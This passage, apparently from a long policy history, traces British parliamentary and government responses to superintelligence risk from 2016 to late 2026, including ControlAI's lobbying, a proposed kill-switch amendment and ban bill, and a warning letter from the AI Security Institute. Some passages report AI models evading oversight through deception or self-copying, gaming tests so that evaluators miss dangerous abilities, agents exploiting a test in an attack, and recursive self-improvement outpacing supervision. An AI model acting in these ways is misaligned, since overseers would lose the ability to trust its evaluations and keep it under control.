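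Karpf's objection holds whatever their motives are, because he asks why the owners of the technology should set its speed at all. It doesn't refute the warning, so a legislator can accept the warning and still reject the author's plan. Something like this happened later in 2026, when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona asked how many more of the AI companies' own engineers and scientists would have to warn the public before Congress regulated the companies. She then called for a ban on superintelligence, which Wang had not proposed.

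## The British Parliament, from early inquiries to a bill to ban superintelligence

Parliament investigates new subjects mainly through select committees, small cross-party groups that question witnesses and publish reports. The government must reply to each report in writing but need not agree with it. Committees published several reports on AI between 2016 and 2024. For three of them, one from the Commons and two from the Lords, the committees heard from witnesses who took long-term risk seriously, but the reports' recommendations mostly concerned other issues.

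### Three inquiries that put the concern aside

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* in October 2016, less than two years after Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. One of its witnesses was Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. Other witnesses included roboticists, research funders and technology companies, and most of the report deals with skills, jobs, biased decisions and the lack of a government strategy. The committee thought it too soon for rules covering the whole field, but it proposed a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, to start examining the ethical and legal questions. The government did not create the commission.

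The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, set up its own AI committee in 2017 under the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. The committee received more than 200 written submissions, including one from Bostrom's institute and one from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, concentrated on narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. The committee complained that press coverage of AI was sometimes sensationalist, and concluded that blanket regulation would be inappropriate at that stage. It instead proposed five principles for a voluntary code. The last principle, that AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people, was about as close as the report came to addressing loss of control.

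The Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models in February 2024, after ChatGPT had come into general use and the heads of the main AI companies had signed the extinction statement. In August 2023, a Commons committee had listed twelve challenges, with the "existential" one last. The Lords committee heard from Ian Hogarth, an investor who had written a newspaper essay against the race to "God-like AI" before becoming chair of the government's AI taskforce. The committee judged extinction almost certain not to happen within three years and highly unlikely within ten. It took smaller catastrophes more seriously and asked the government to work out what the warning signs would be. But it thought ministers had taken too narrow a view of AI safety, and told them to focus more on the opportunities and on nearer problems such as copyright and competition.

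The first two committees had practical reasons to move on from superintelligence. A committee needs a recommendation that some department can carry out, and in those years the people who worried about superintelligence were mostly asking for more research. Members also could not settle disputes between experts, whereas nobody disputed that schools were short of computing teachers. In 2024 the committee considered the concern properly but set it aside because it judged the risk unlikely. This counts against a simple version of Haas's theory. The experts had access to the committees at the right moment, and their evidence was on the record, but it did not change what the committees recommended.

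### ControlAI's briefings

In late 2024 ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti founded, stopped relying on committees and began approaching members one at a time. García Martínez, one of the group's policy advisers, describes how she did this in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She wrote to members she had never met, kept writing until they answered, and asked for 45 minutes. At the end of each meeting she asked which colleagues might be interested. She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the people she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, typically because they had used ChatGPT for something like drafting a speech. An MP has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers (members of the Lords) have none.

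By her account, she began with the 2023 extinction statement and put the list of signatories on the table. If she had opened by saying that AI might cause extinction, members would have asked how, and she did not think an unknown campaigner could answer convincingly on her own authority. She explained who Hinton and Bengio were and pointed out Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Some members remarked that even Bill Gates was on the list. She then explained why researchers cannot fully control what they build. Some members suspected that the executives were advertising. In reply, she cited Hinton's departure from Google, as Hinton himself had done, and added that some employees had been willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares.

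This resembles two-step flow, except that the opinion leaders were names on a sheet of paper brought by a stranger. García Martínez also brought press cuttings, which members often asked to keep, and a YouGov poll that ControlAI had helped to commission, in which 79 per cent of respondents wanted a British AI regulator. She is writing for other campaigners, so she has good reason to be accurate about technique and less reason to dwell on meetings that went badly.

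Each briefing ended with a request to publicly support ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said that mitigating the risk of extinction should be a global priority. It praises specialised AI but says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

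That promise came from the Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto, and LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complains that no bill had appeared more than a year later. This made the statement easy to sign, since a Labour MP could back it without departing from party policy and a Conservative could back it to embarrass the government. The statement does not mention a ban, and its supporters acknowledged only that eminent people had expressed concern about extinction, although García Martínez says they acknowledged the concern itself.

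### Who the supporters are

Friedman (2025), in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, reported that the number of supporters passed 100 in the second week of December 2025. By 5 May 2026 it was 125, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Only about 46 of the 125 were among the 650 members of the House of Commons, though newspapers often call the supporters MPs. A similar number were peers. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures, which have no vote on a Westminster bill. ControlAI's public list has 16 from Scotland, nine from Wales and seven from Northern Ireland. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, gave the total as more than 125 in late July.

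Some of the supporters are well placed to judge. Viscount Camrose was the minister for AI when the Lords reported on language models in 2024, and Lord Browne is a former defence secretary. Lord Clement-Jones, whose committee thought blanket regulation inappropriate in 2018, is also a supporter. He almost certainly knew of the danger before any campaigner raised it with him, since his committee had received evidence on it. What AI companies released over the following eight years probably did more to change his position than any 45-minute meeting with a campaigner.

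The campaign's other figures are self-reported, and nobody outside the group has checked them. García Martínez reported that one in three of the members she met had signed by May 2025. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, put the rate at about one in two and claimed more than 200 briefings by January 2026, a total that includes other countries. For Britain, ControlAI reports briefing over 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office. lgonza gives the fullest account, reporting more than 160 meetings and a conversion rate of 48.5 per cent among members who did not already support the cause. At that rate, the meetings would explain roughly 80 of the 125 signatures. The rest must have come from people who signed by email or agreed before being briefed. Members who accept a meeting about AI risk are also likely to be more open to the message than those who ignore the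 emails.

In their article, lgonza and a co-author call the campaign one of the fastest in recent British politics. They disclose that they belong to a volunteer community that works with ControlAI. They compare the campaign with eight others, including Zero Hour, which signed up 246 parliamentarians for a climate and nature bill in about five and a half years. ControlAI signed up parliamentarians about twice as fast, with three people working on Parliament and no contacts to begin with. But the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, nearly twice as many MPs as ControlAI did in sixteen months. They also say that ControlAI reached 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, but that figure seems to count supporters from the devolved legislatures without including those legislatures' members in the total. The 93 supporters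 at Westminster are between 6 and 7 per cent of all MPs and peers.

The same article makes a more useful comparison, of access to ministers. Official disclosures show that from late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 meetings with AI companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. The writers warn that the comparison is not like for like, because the companies were trying to reach ministers while ControlAI was trying to reach ordinary members. That is fair, but it also shows that ControlAI had built its support among members who seldom make British policy.

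The campaign had some ties to the people behind the open letters. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, among ControlAI's backers. Journalists have sometimes overstated the connection. Friedman's article originally said that Hinton and Bengio supported ControlAI's campaign. It now carries a correction, because the group's page only cites them as signatories of the 2023 statement. An MP who skims a briefing could easily make the same mistake.

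ControlAI has since taken the method abroad. In Canada, where it had one member of staff, lgonza reports meetings with 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Miotti says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included Miotti and a colleague; Tegmark and Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute; Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and the researcher David Krueger. If Miotti's account is right, the campaign persuaded legislators to hold hearings and then, with its allies, supplied a good part of the testimony, which makes the hearings weak evidence that the Canadian Parliament has reached its own view. They still count as inquiry, the second stage of uptake, which the British Parliament took longer to reach.

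### Debates, December 2025 and January 2026

Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can raise a subject but cannot vote on it. He is not on ControlAI's list, and the group does not include the debate among its results, so MPs could raise the subject without ControlAI.

In a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate*, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer recalled contributions on biased data, copyright, chatbots and British Sign Language as well as existential risk. He attacked the government as inconsistent because Labour had promised binding rules, yet the technology secretary had just suggested to a committee that there would be no general AI law in this Parliament. But Spencer did not want a treaty. He called it "naive at best and dangerous at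 worst" to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI, and wanted Britain to build its own capacity quickly.

Two debates in the Lords were much more focused. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. He cited a warning from the Director General of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence.

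ControlAI says that its coalition led to both debates, and the claim is credible. Fairfax and Hunt are both supporters, and in the second debate Clement-Jones referred to Hunt's description of ControlAI's campaign and repeated its proposals. Lovkush's *A pause on superintelligent AI* reprints long extracts from the speeches, and some of the language matches García Martínez's advice to campaigners. She recommends telling members that AI is "grown, not built" and quoting Amodei's remark that researchers understand perhaps 3 per cent of how these systems work. Clement-Jones used the 3 per cent figure and said in his next sentence that AI systems are grown. He may have picked up both lines elsewhere, since they circulate widely among people who worry about AI, but the overlap is better evidence of influence than timing alone.

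The peers cited many experts. Hunt quoted Amodei on biological weapons and the government's AI Security Institute on "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, reported that Hassabis had said at Davos the week before that he would support a halt if every other country and company agreed to one. She also mentioned the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition. Lord Strasburger described recursive self-improvement and power-seeking machines, and closed with Hinton's comment that it is a good time to be 76.

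Some of the evidence cited in the chamber was overstated. Strasburger said that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, put the share at 48 per cent, and the median answer was a 5 per cent chance. Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a treaty that every country had signed within two years. Governments agreed it in 1987, but it did not reach universal ratification until 2009. Neither error destroys the argument, since even a 5 per cent chance of extinction would be alarming, but both show how evidence gets distorted when members rely on material that they have no staff to check.

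Other peers took the danger seriously but doubted that a moratorium was the remedy. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, thought one impossible while President Trump was in office, because the United States would not regulate and would probably obstruct others. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, concluded after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He preferred Baroness Harding's idea of a commission on the ethics of advanced AI, perhaps with the Turing Institute's help. The Commons committee had proposed something similar in 2016. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), Harding's model was Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment, which proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research long before anybody could keep an embryo alive for that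 long. Lord Patel expected moratoriums to fail, and Lord Stevenson wanted an assurance that the government would not suppress superintelligence at all.

In Lovkush's extracts, four of the five peers who favour a moratorium or prohibition are on ControlAI's list, while none of the four who doubted or opposed one is. ControlAI's briefings may have persuaded its supporters, or ControlAI may have recruited peers who already leaned that way. The peers who had not joined the campaign were mostly unconvinced by its remedy, even when they agreed about the danger.

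The minister who replied avoided the word superintelligence. She said that the AI Security Institute tracked capabilities that might help AI escape human control, but spent much of her speech on investment, including more than £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies. Later answers followed the same pattern. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when a member asked in May 2026 where the AI bill was, the minister answered that the government had delivered 75 per cent of its AI action plan. It also reports that peers heard about a "regulation for growth" bill in July.

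### A kill switch and a ban

Since the government would not introduce a law, supporters tried to amend a bill already going through Parliament. On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, and a cross-party group proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. Data centres would have to install equipment to shut AI systems down and regularly rehearse shutdowns, and could challenge an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The 11 MPs behind the amendment ranged from John McDonnell on Labour's left to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne.

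ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked on the amendment with Sobel and that it could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. But a member could support the power without believing in superintelligence, because it would apply equally to a foreign government using British computers for an attack. Clement-Jones proposed a version in the Lords in September. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* describes it as a last resort. The government rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

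On 8 September Sobel went further and introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI had drafted it, presented it to the Prime Minister's office and advertised on its website for a member willing to introduce it. The group's published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state rather than by how intelligent it is. An AI system qualifies if it could seriously damage British security because it can defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

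A court would struggle to apply that definition before a system had demonstrated its abilities, and nobody wants to wait for that. Most of the draft therefore concerns what it calls precursors. Computing suppliers designated by a minister would have to keep a register of their customers. Developers would have to take precautions against making their systems materially better at four skills: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. If a company's model improved at one of these, the law would presume a substantial risk that the company was helping to develop superintelligence.

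The draft also makes it a crime to pursue automated AI research, in which AI systems set the direction of the work without a person approving each important stage. This is the most direct attempt in any British proposal to outlaw recursive self-improvement. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Having good intentions or following a voluntary safety code would not be a defence.

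The human-approval test would leave much AI-assisted research legal. The four skills are a bigger problem for the industry, since a general improvement in a model may well make it better at hacking, even if its developer didn't intend that. The draft also has mistakes that government lawyers would normally catch. For instance, its penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection. Because the largest AI developers are mostly in the United States and China, the bill would also require the government to seek an international ban.

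Sobel presented the bill as a matter of national security. In his speech, which Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes, he compared superintelligence to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told colleagues that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation* (2026) connects the bill with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents that summer. Those incidents surely helped Sobel get attention, but they cannot explain why the bill exists, because ControlAI had a draft by May, two months before the attack. Sobel wrote in July that he had joined ControlAI's coalition, and called the events of that summer an early warning shot. This fits Kingdon's account well, because ControlAI had its remedy ready before an event made people listen.

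Even so, the bill had little chance of becoming law. Sobel used the ten-minute rule, which gives an MP without a government post ten minutes to argue for a new law. The Commons debates members' own bills on only a few Fridays, and those without government support usually run out of time. The second reading of Sobel's bill, its first full debate, was scheduled for 13 November.

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, on 11 September asking him to support a ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that they included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, once head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a treaty. ControlAI published the letter. It had fewer signatories than the earlier statement, which 93 MPs and peers had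 backed by May, and at least one of them, the broadcaster Baroness Benjamin, was not among those 93. Some members who had asked for binding regulation evidently held back from a ban, although others may not have answered in time.

The government had already refused to back the bill, saying it was not the right approach, but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). In the week that Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed his warning, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, questioned Burnham about AI in the Commons. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also provide solutions.

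The researchers' posts seem to have moved one politician to act, without persuading him of ControlAI's remedy. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* describes a letter from Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, to Burnham, Guterres and the head of the OECD. Jones wrote that governments must now step in, whether the warnings were about the end of humanity or "marketing hype". He wanted a treaty for safe development and specifically did not want a ban on innovation or science.

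The heads of eight national newspapers urged Burnham to support a private member's bill other than the one to ban superintelligence. It would require software that collects material from websites to identify itself. In their letter, quoted in Press Gazette's *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*, they complained that much of the debate "fixates on distant, existential risks" while unidentified bots were already taking their work. They have a direct interest because they own the websites. But their request was much more modest than a ban, and it was competing for the same few Fridays on which the Commons debates private members' bills.

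### Two committees in autumn 2026

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers chaired by Sobel, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its report came out six days after Sobel's bill and two days after Amodei's essay. The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) presented the report as following a market panic over extinction, but the committee had begun its inquiry in 2025, well before the essay appeared.

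Its subject was also different. According to LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*, the committee found that existing laws deal with the users of AI rather than its designers, and that regulators cannot test systems before release. It worried about privacy and about people who have no way to challenge a machine's decision about them. It wanted heavier duties for riskier systems and a ban on uses incompatible with human rights. These findings and proposals do not depend on superintelligence, and they are closer to the concerns of critics such as Gebru than to those of ControlAI. Sobel's dual role does connect the campaign and the committee, but the recommendations LBC describes are not the campaign's.

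The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed the subject more directly in November with *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, which called for an AI safety and security bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training and testing, and delay or prohibit a release. Ten years earlier, in 2016, the science committee had thought it too soon for rules across the field.

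The committee seems to have reached its conclusion mostly on evidence it gathered itself. A summary of the hearings by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, does not mention ControlAI. Former employees of AI companies described commercial pressure, and contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from speaking out, much as the employees' open letter of 2024 had. Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but it found that each company set its own threshold and judged its own results. It also heard that outside evaluators have no guaranteed access, and that nobody can reliably recall a model once people have copied it widely. MPs could accept these findings about how companies behave now whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

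The evidence was independent of the campaign, but the former employees belong to the same circle of insiders as the people who have been signing open letters and giving warnings. The committee also made an economic case that ControlAI does not rely on. It calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that businesses would adopt the technology more readily if they trusted the safeguards. Ministers had said they cared mainly about growth, and this argument gives members who share that priority a reason to regulate.

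Neither report binds the government. But Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) covers a warning that Burnham himself gave to another committee that month. The business committee asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, along with an assessment of the options for a treaty, and insisted that international negotiations must not delay domestic safeguards.

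## The British government, from the Bletchley summit to the warning of November 2026

Ministers can spend money and invite foreign governments without waiting for Parliament, and in 2023 they took up the concern about advanced AI much faster than the select committees did. In March a government white paper on AI regulation mentioned existential risk only briefly, as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk. By November Rishi Sunak, the Conservative Prime Minister, had founded an institute to test AI models for dangerous abilities and had persuaded the United States and China to sign the same declaration on the risks of such models.

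### Spring and summer 2023

The white paper came out on 29 March, in the same week as the pause letter. On 13 April the *Financial Times* published an essay by Ian Hogarth, who had invested in several AI companies, including Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were racing towards what he called God-like AI, which could make the human race obsolete or destroy it, and that governments had to step in. He discussed the idea of an "island", a sealed and heavily guarded laboratory that would be the only place where such research was allowed.

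On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its main purpose was to build Britain's own capability in these models and encourage their use. On 18 May Sunak, travelling to a summit in Japan, told reporters that AI needed guardrails. On 24 May he met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis at Downing Street, and the official account lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed.

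The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to that meeting. Sunak recalled the three men telling him that AI was accelerating, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security, and said the pace "was surprising even to them". Sunak had found the money a month earlier and was already talking about guardrails, so the meeting cannot explain everything, but it may better explain why the money went to safety.

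The extinction statement appeared six days later, and Sunak responded that the government was looking very carefully at the matter. On 7 June, in Washington, he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. On 12 June he told a London technology conference that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. On 18 June, nine weeks after the essay, he appointed Hogarth to chair the taskforce.

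Under Hogarth, the taskforce turned from building models to testing them. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Bengio joined its advisory board, alongside the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, became one of its partners. Ministers had started the programme for industrial reasons, but people who worried about losing control of the technology now directed it.

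Sunak also wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation, an ambition that had as much to do with the country's standing after leaving the European Union as with superintelligence. But he could have pursued prestige through a summit on almost any aspect of AI, so his choice of frontier AI needs a further explanation, and the influence of the people around him may provide one.

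### The advisers

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, advised the taskforce and became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. The other was Jonathan Black, an experienced official. Henry de Zoete, a former political adviser turned entrepreneur, advised Sunak on AI inside Downing Street. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student of the AI safety researcher David Krueger at Cambridge, had been advising the technology department since April. Krueger joined the taskforce.

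Clifford openly acted as a broker. In June he urged an audience at an effective altruism conference in London to join the government or take a secondment there, because each side knew too little about the other. He warned them that apocalyptic language seldom persuaded policymakers.

The best record of private access to government comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks. In July 2023 its staff contributed to a paper on regulating frontier AI, with co-authors from universities, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In an update the following month, the centre said it had presented the paper at Downing Street to the Prime Minister's special advisers on AI and senior officials from the technology department. Its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, was due to spend a day a week in the department before the summit.

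Ministers' later actions fit a modest version of the claim that the paper influenced them. In September they said the summit would concentrate on frontier AI, the paper's subject, but they did not adopt the licensing scheme for powerful models that the paper explored. Even their use of the word "frontier" is uncertain evidence of influence, because the companies were calling their own products frontier models that summer.

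A government spokesperson denied that effective altruists had shaped the policy and said that ministers had consulted widely. Andrea Miotti, who went on to found ControlAI, thought the safety researchers were too close to the AI companies and spoke of regulatory capture. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said that groups like his had been petitioning governments for years. He doubted that they had become any better at it and thought the world had simply got worse. He had a reason to play down his own side's influence, but his account also explains why Hogarth, Clifford and the rest found ministers so receptive in 2023, after similar evidence to the Commons and Lords committees of 2016 and 2017 had changed so little.

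### What Bletchley produced

On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech at the Royal Society and attributed it to hundreds of leading AI experts. He called losing control of superintelligence an unlikely and extreme case, told people not to lose sleep over it, and said Britain would not rush to regulate. He also announced the AI Safety Institute, which would take over the taskforce's work.

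Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union signed the declaration at Bletchley Park on 1 November. They recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, "even catastrophic" harm, whether intended or not. They agreed to identify shared risks through scientific research and to develop policies to address them, though these could differ between countries. They also said that companies building frontier AI had a particularly strong responsibility for its safety, and promised to meet again. The declaration did not require signatories to pass laws, stop projects or open laboratories to inspection.

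China's signature was the surprise. Sunak had insisted on inviting China, arguing that a serious strategy had to involve all the leading AI powers. His predecessor Liz Truss had asked him to withdraw the invitation. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, who told the summit that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI.

China gave up very little by signing. Two weeks earlier, its government had published its own proposals for global AI governance, which included keeping AI under human control. Chinese scientists had also been discussing the danger with foreign colleagues. Shortly before the summit, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, joined Bengio and others in warning about uncontrolled frontier AI. The concern had therefore reached eminent people in China, though it isn't clear that they persuaded their government to sign.

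On the second day, eleven participants, including the United States and the European Union but not China, reached a more practical agreement with the leading companies that governments should help to test new models before and after release. The arrangement was voluntary, and the institute has depended on companies' goodwill ever since.

Critics thought Sunak had chosen the wrong subject. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts called the summit a missed opportunity because it neglected workers and communities already affected by AI. Kamala Harris, then US Vice-President, spoke in London of an elderly man who lost his health care because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not existential for him. Others rejected the premise. Read's *Annex A*, a briefing on AI and democracy, quotes the Google researcher François Chollet, who denied that any existing model or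 technique could lead to extinction, even if scaled up a long way. Joelle Pineau of Meta objected that rational discussion becomes impossible once somebody assigns an infinite cost to one outcome. Her warning about method is fair, but it does not apply to the declaration, which referred to catastrophe in general and did not mention extinction.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union went further on loss of control, recognising that a model might evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. China attended but did not join the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company would set its own level, a weakness that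 the Commons business committee complained about two years later.

### The report that Bengio chairs

At Bletchley, Sunak also commissioned an international report on the science of AI safety. He had cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose assessments inform climate negotiations, as a model. Bengio agreed to chair the report, and his team published an interim version before the Seoul summit and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

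Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. For the International AI Safety Report, governments and bodies such as the UN nominate experts to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. Because governments do not approve the text, it is harder for them to weaken the report but easier to ignore it. The report reviews published research and does not recommend particular policies. About 100 experts worked on each full edition, and the British institute provides the secretariat.

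Bengio had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, but the 2025 edition reads like the work of people who disagree. Its senior advisers included both Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who thinks AI should be treated as a normal technology.

The 2026 edition defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It says that experts differ widely on how likely this is. In its assessment, existing systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously for long periods. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use and at finding loopholes in tests, so an evaluator might miss a dangerous ability. In the Hugging Face attack five months later, agents exploited a test, but OpenAI was able to contain them, so the attack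 would not have met the report's definition of loss of control.

The United States, which had supported the first edition, declined to back the second. By then the politics of the subject had changed.

### Paris and the change of name

France renamed the third meeting the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Macron's government wanted to talk about investment, public services, jobs and the environment, and safety became one subject among several. J. D. Vance, the new US Vice-President, told delegates that he had come to discuss opportunity and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

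About 60 governments and international bodies, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, for very different stated reasons. Vance objected to excessive regulation and to international rules that might restrain American companies. The British government said that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Many people in London suspected that Keir Starmer, the Labour Prime Minister since July 2024, wanted to stay on good terms with Donald Trump, which his office denied. The government may have had both motives.

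Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change pleased people who associated "safety" with policing opinions. Campaigners against AI's present harms had more reason to complain than those who feared superintelligence.

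Loss of control remained part of the institute's remit. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle cited Bengio's 2025 report to warn Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. That summer the institute launched a £15 million international fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In December 2025 it reported that models succeeded in 60 per cent of its tests of the skills needed for self-replication, up from 5 per cent two years earlier.

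The government made less progress on legislation than on research. Labour pledged binding regulation but produced no bill. Ritchie concedes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for the pledge in 2024 rested heavily on abilities that AI did not yet have. A minister who had to find parliamentary time for a law could reasonably delay this one at least until AI had those abilities.

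### The return of the warning

By spring 2026 some of them had arrived in computer security. The institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was substantially more capable of attacking computer systems than any model it had tested. The government cited this finding in a letter to business leaders that April, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

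Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the week of 23 July (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), the same week that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Burnham later admitted in testimony that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to his Cabinet, and said he was extremely relieved that he had (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). He credited the minister, Kanishka Narayan, with greatly improving everyone's understanding of the subject within a few months.

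In September, Burnham first proposed using Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to broker a global AI agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker. The proposal came 11 days after the letter from more than 70 MPs and peers that suggested using the presidency to seek a treaty, and ten days after Amodei's essay. He may have taken the idea from either, or noticed that Britain was about to chair the G20. He made the proposal two months before the institute wrote to him.

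*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is dated 29 November and runs to four pages. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote it as the institute's two directors. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI in 2023.

Their main subject was recursive self-improvement. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this was already speeding up development. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they said recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They found no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded that AI might advance beyond people's ability to supervise it if development continued on its current course, a conclusion they prefaced with "we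 believe, though remain highly uncertain".

Inc. Russia summarises their evidence more fully. In August, Claude did most of the work on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents whose daily output equalled nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Neither figure measures AI building its successor without human involvement, and Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous process of that kind.

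The directors argued that partial automation is dangerous too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company has to use other AI systems to check the work, and any mistake those systems miss can carry over into the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, so officials may learn late what the models can do. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the directors added that clear signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun.

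According to Inc. Russia, they acknowledged that shortages of computing power or new training data could slow progress and prove them wrong, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. They also acknowledged that many of the figures came from the companies' own estimates.

### Burnham's evidence and the Manchester Compact

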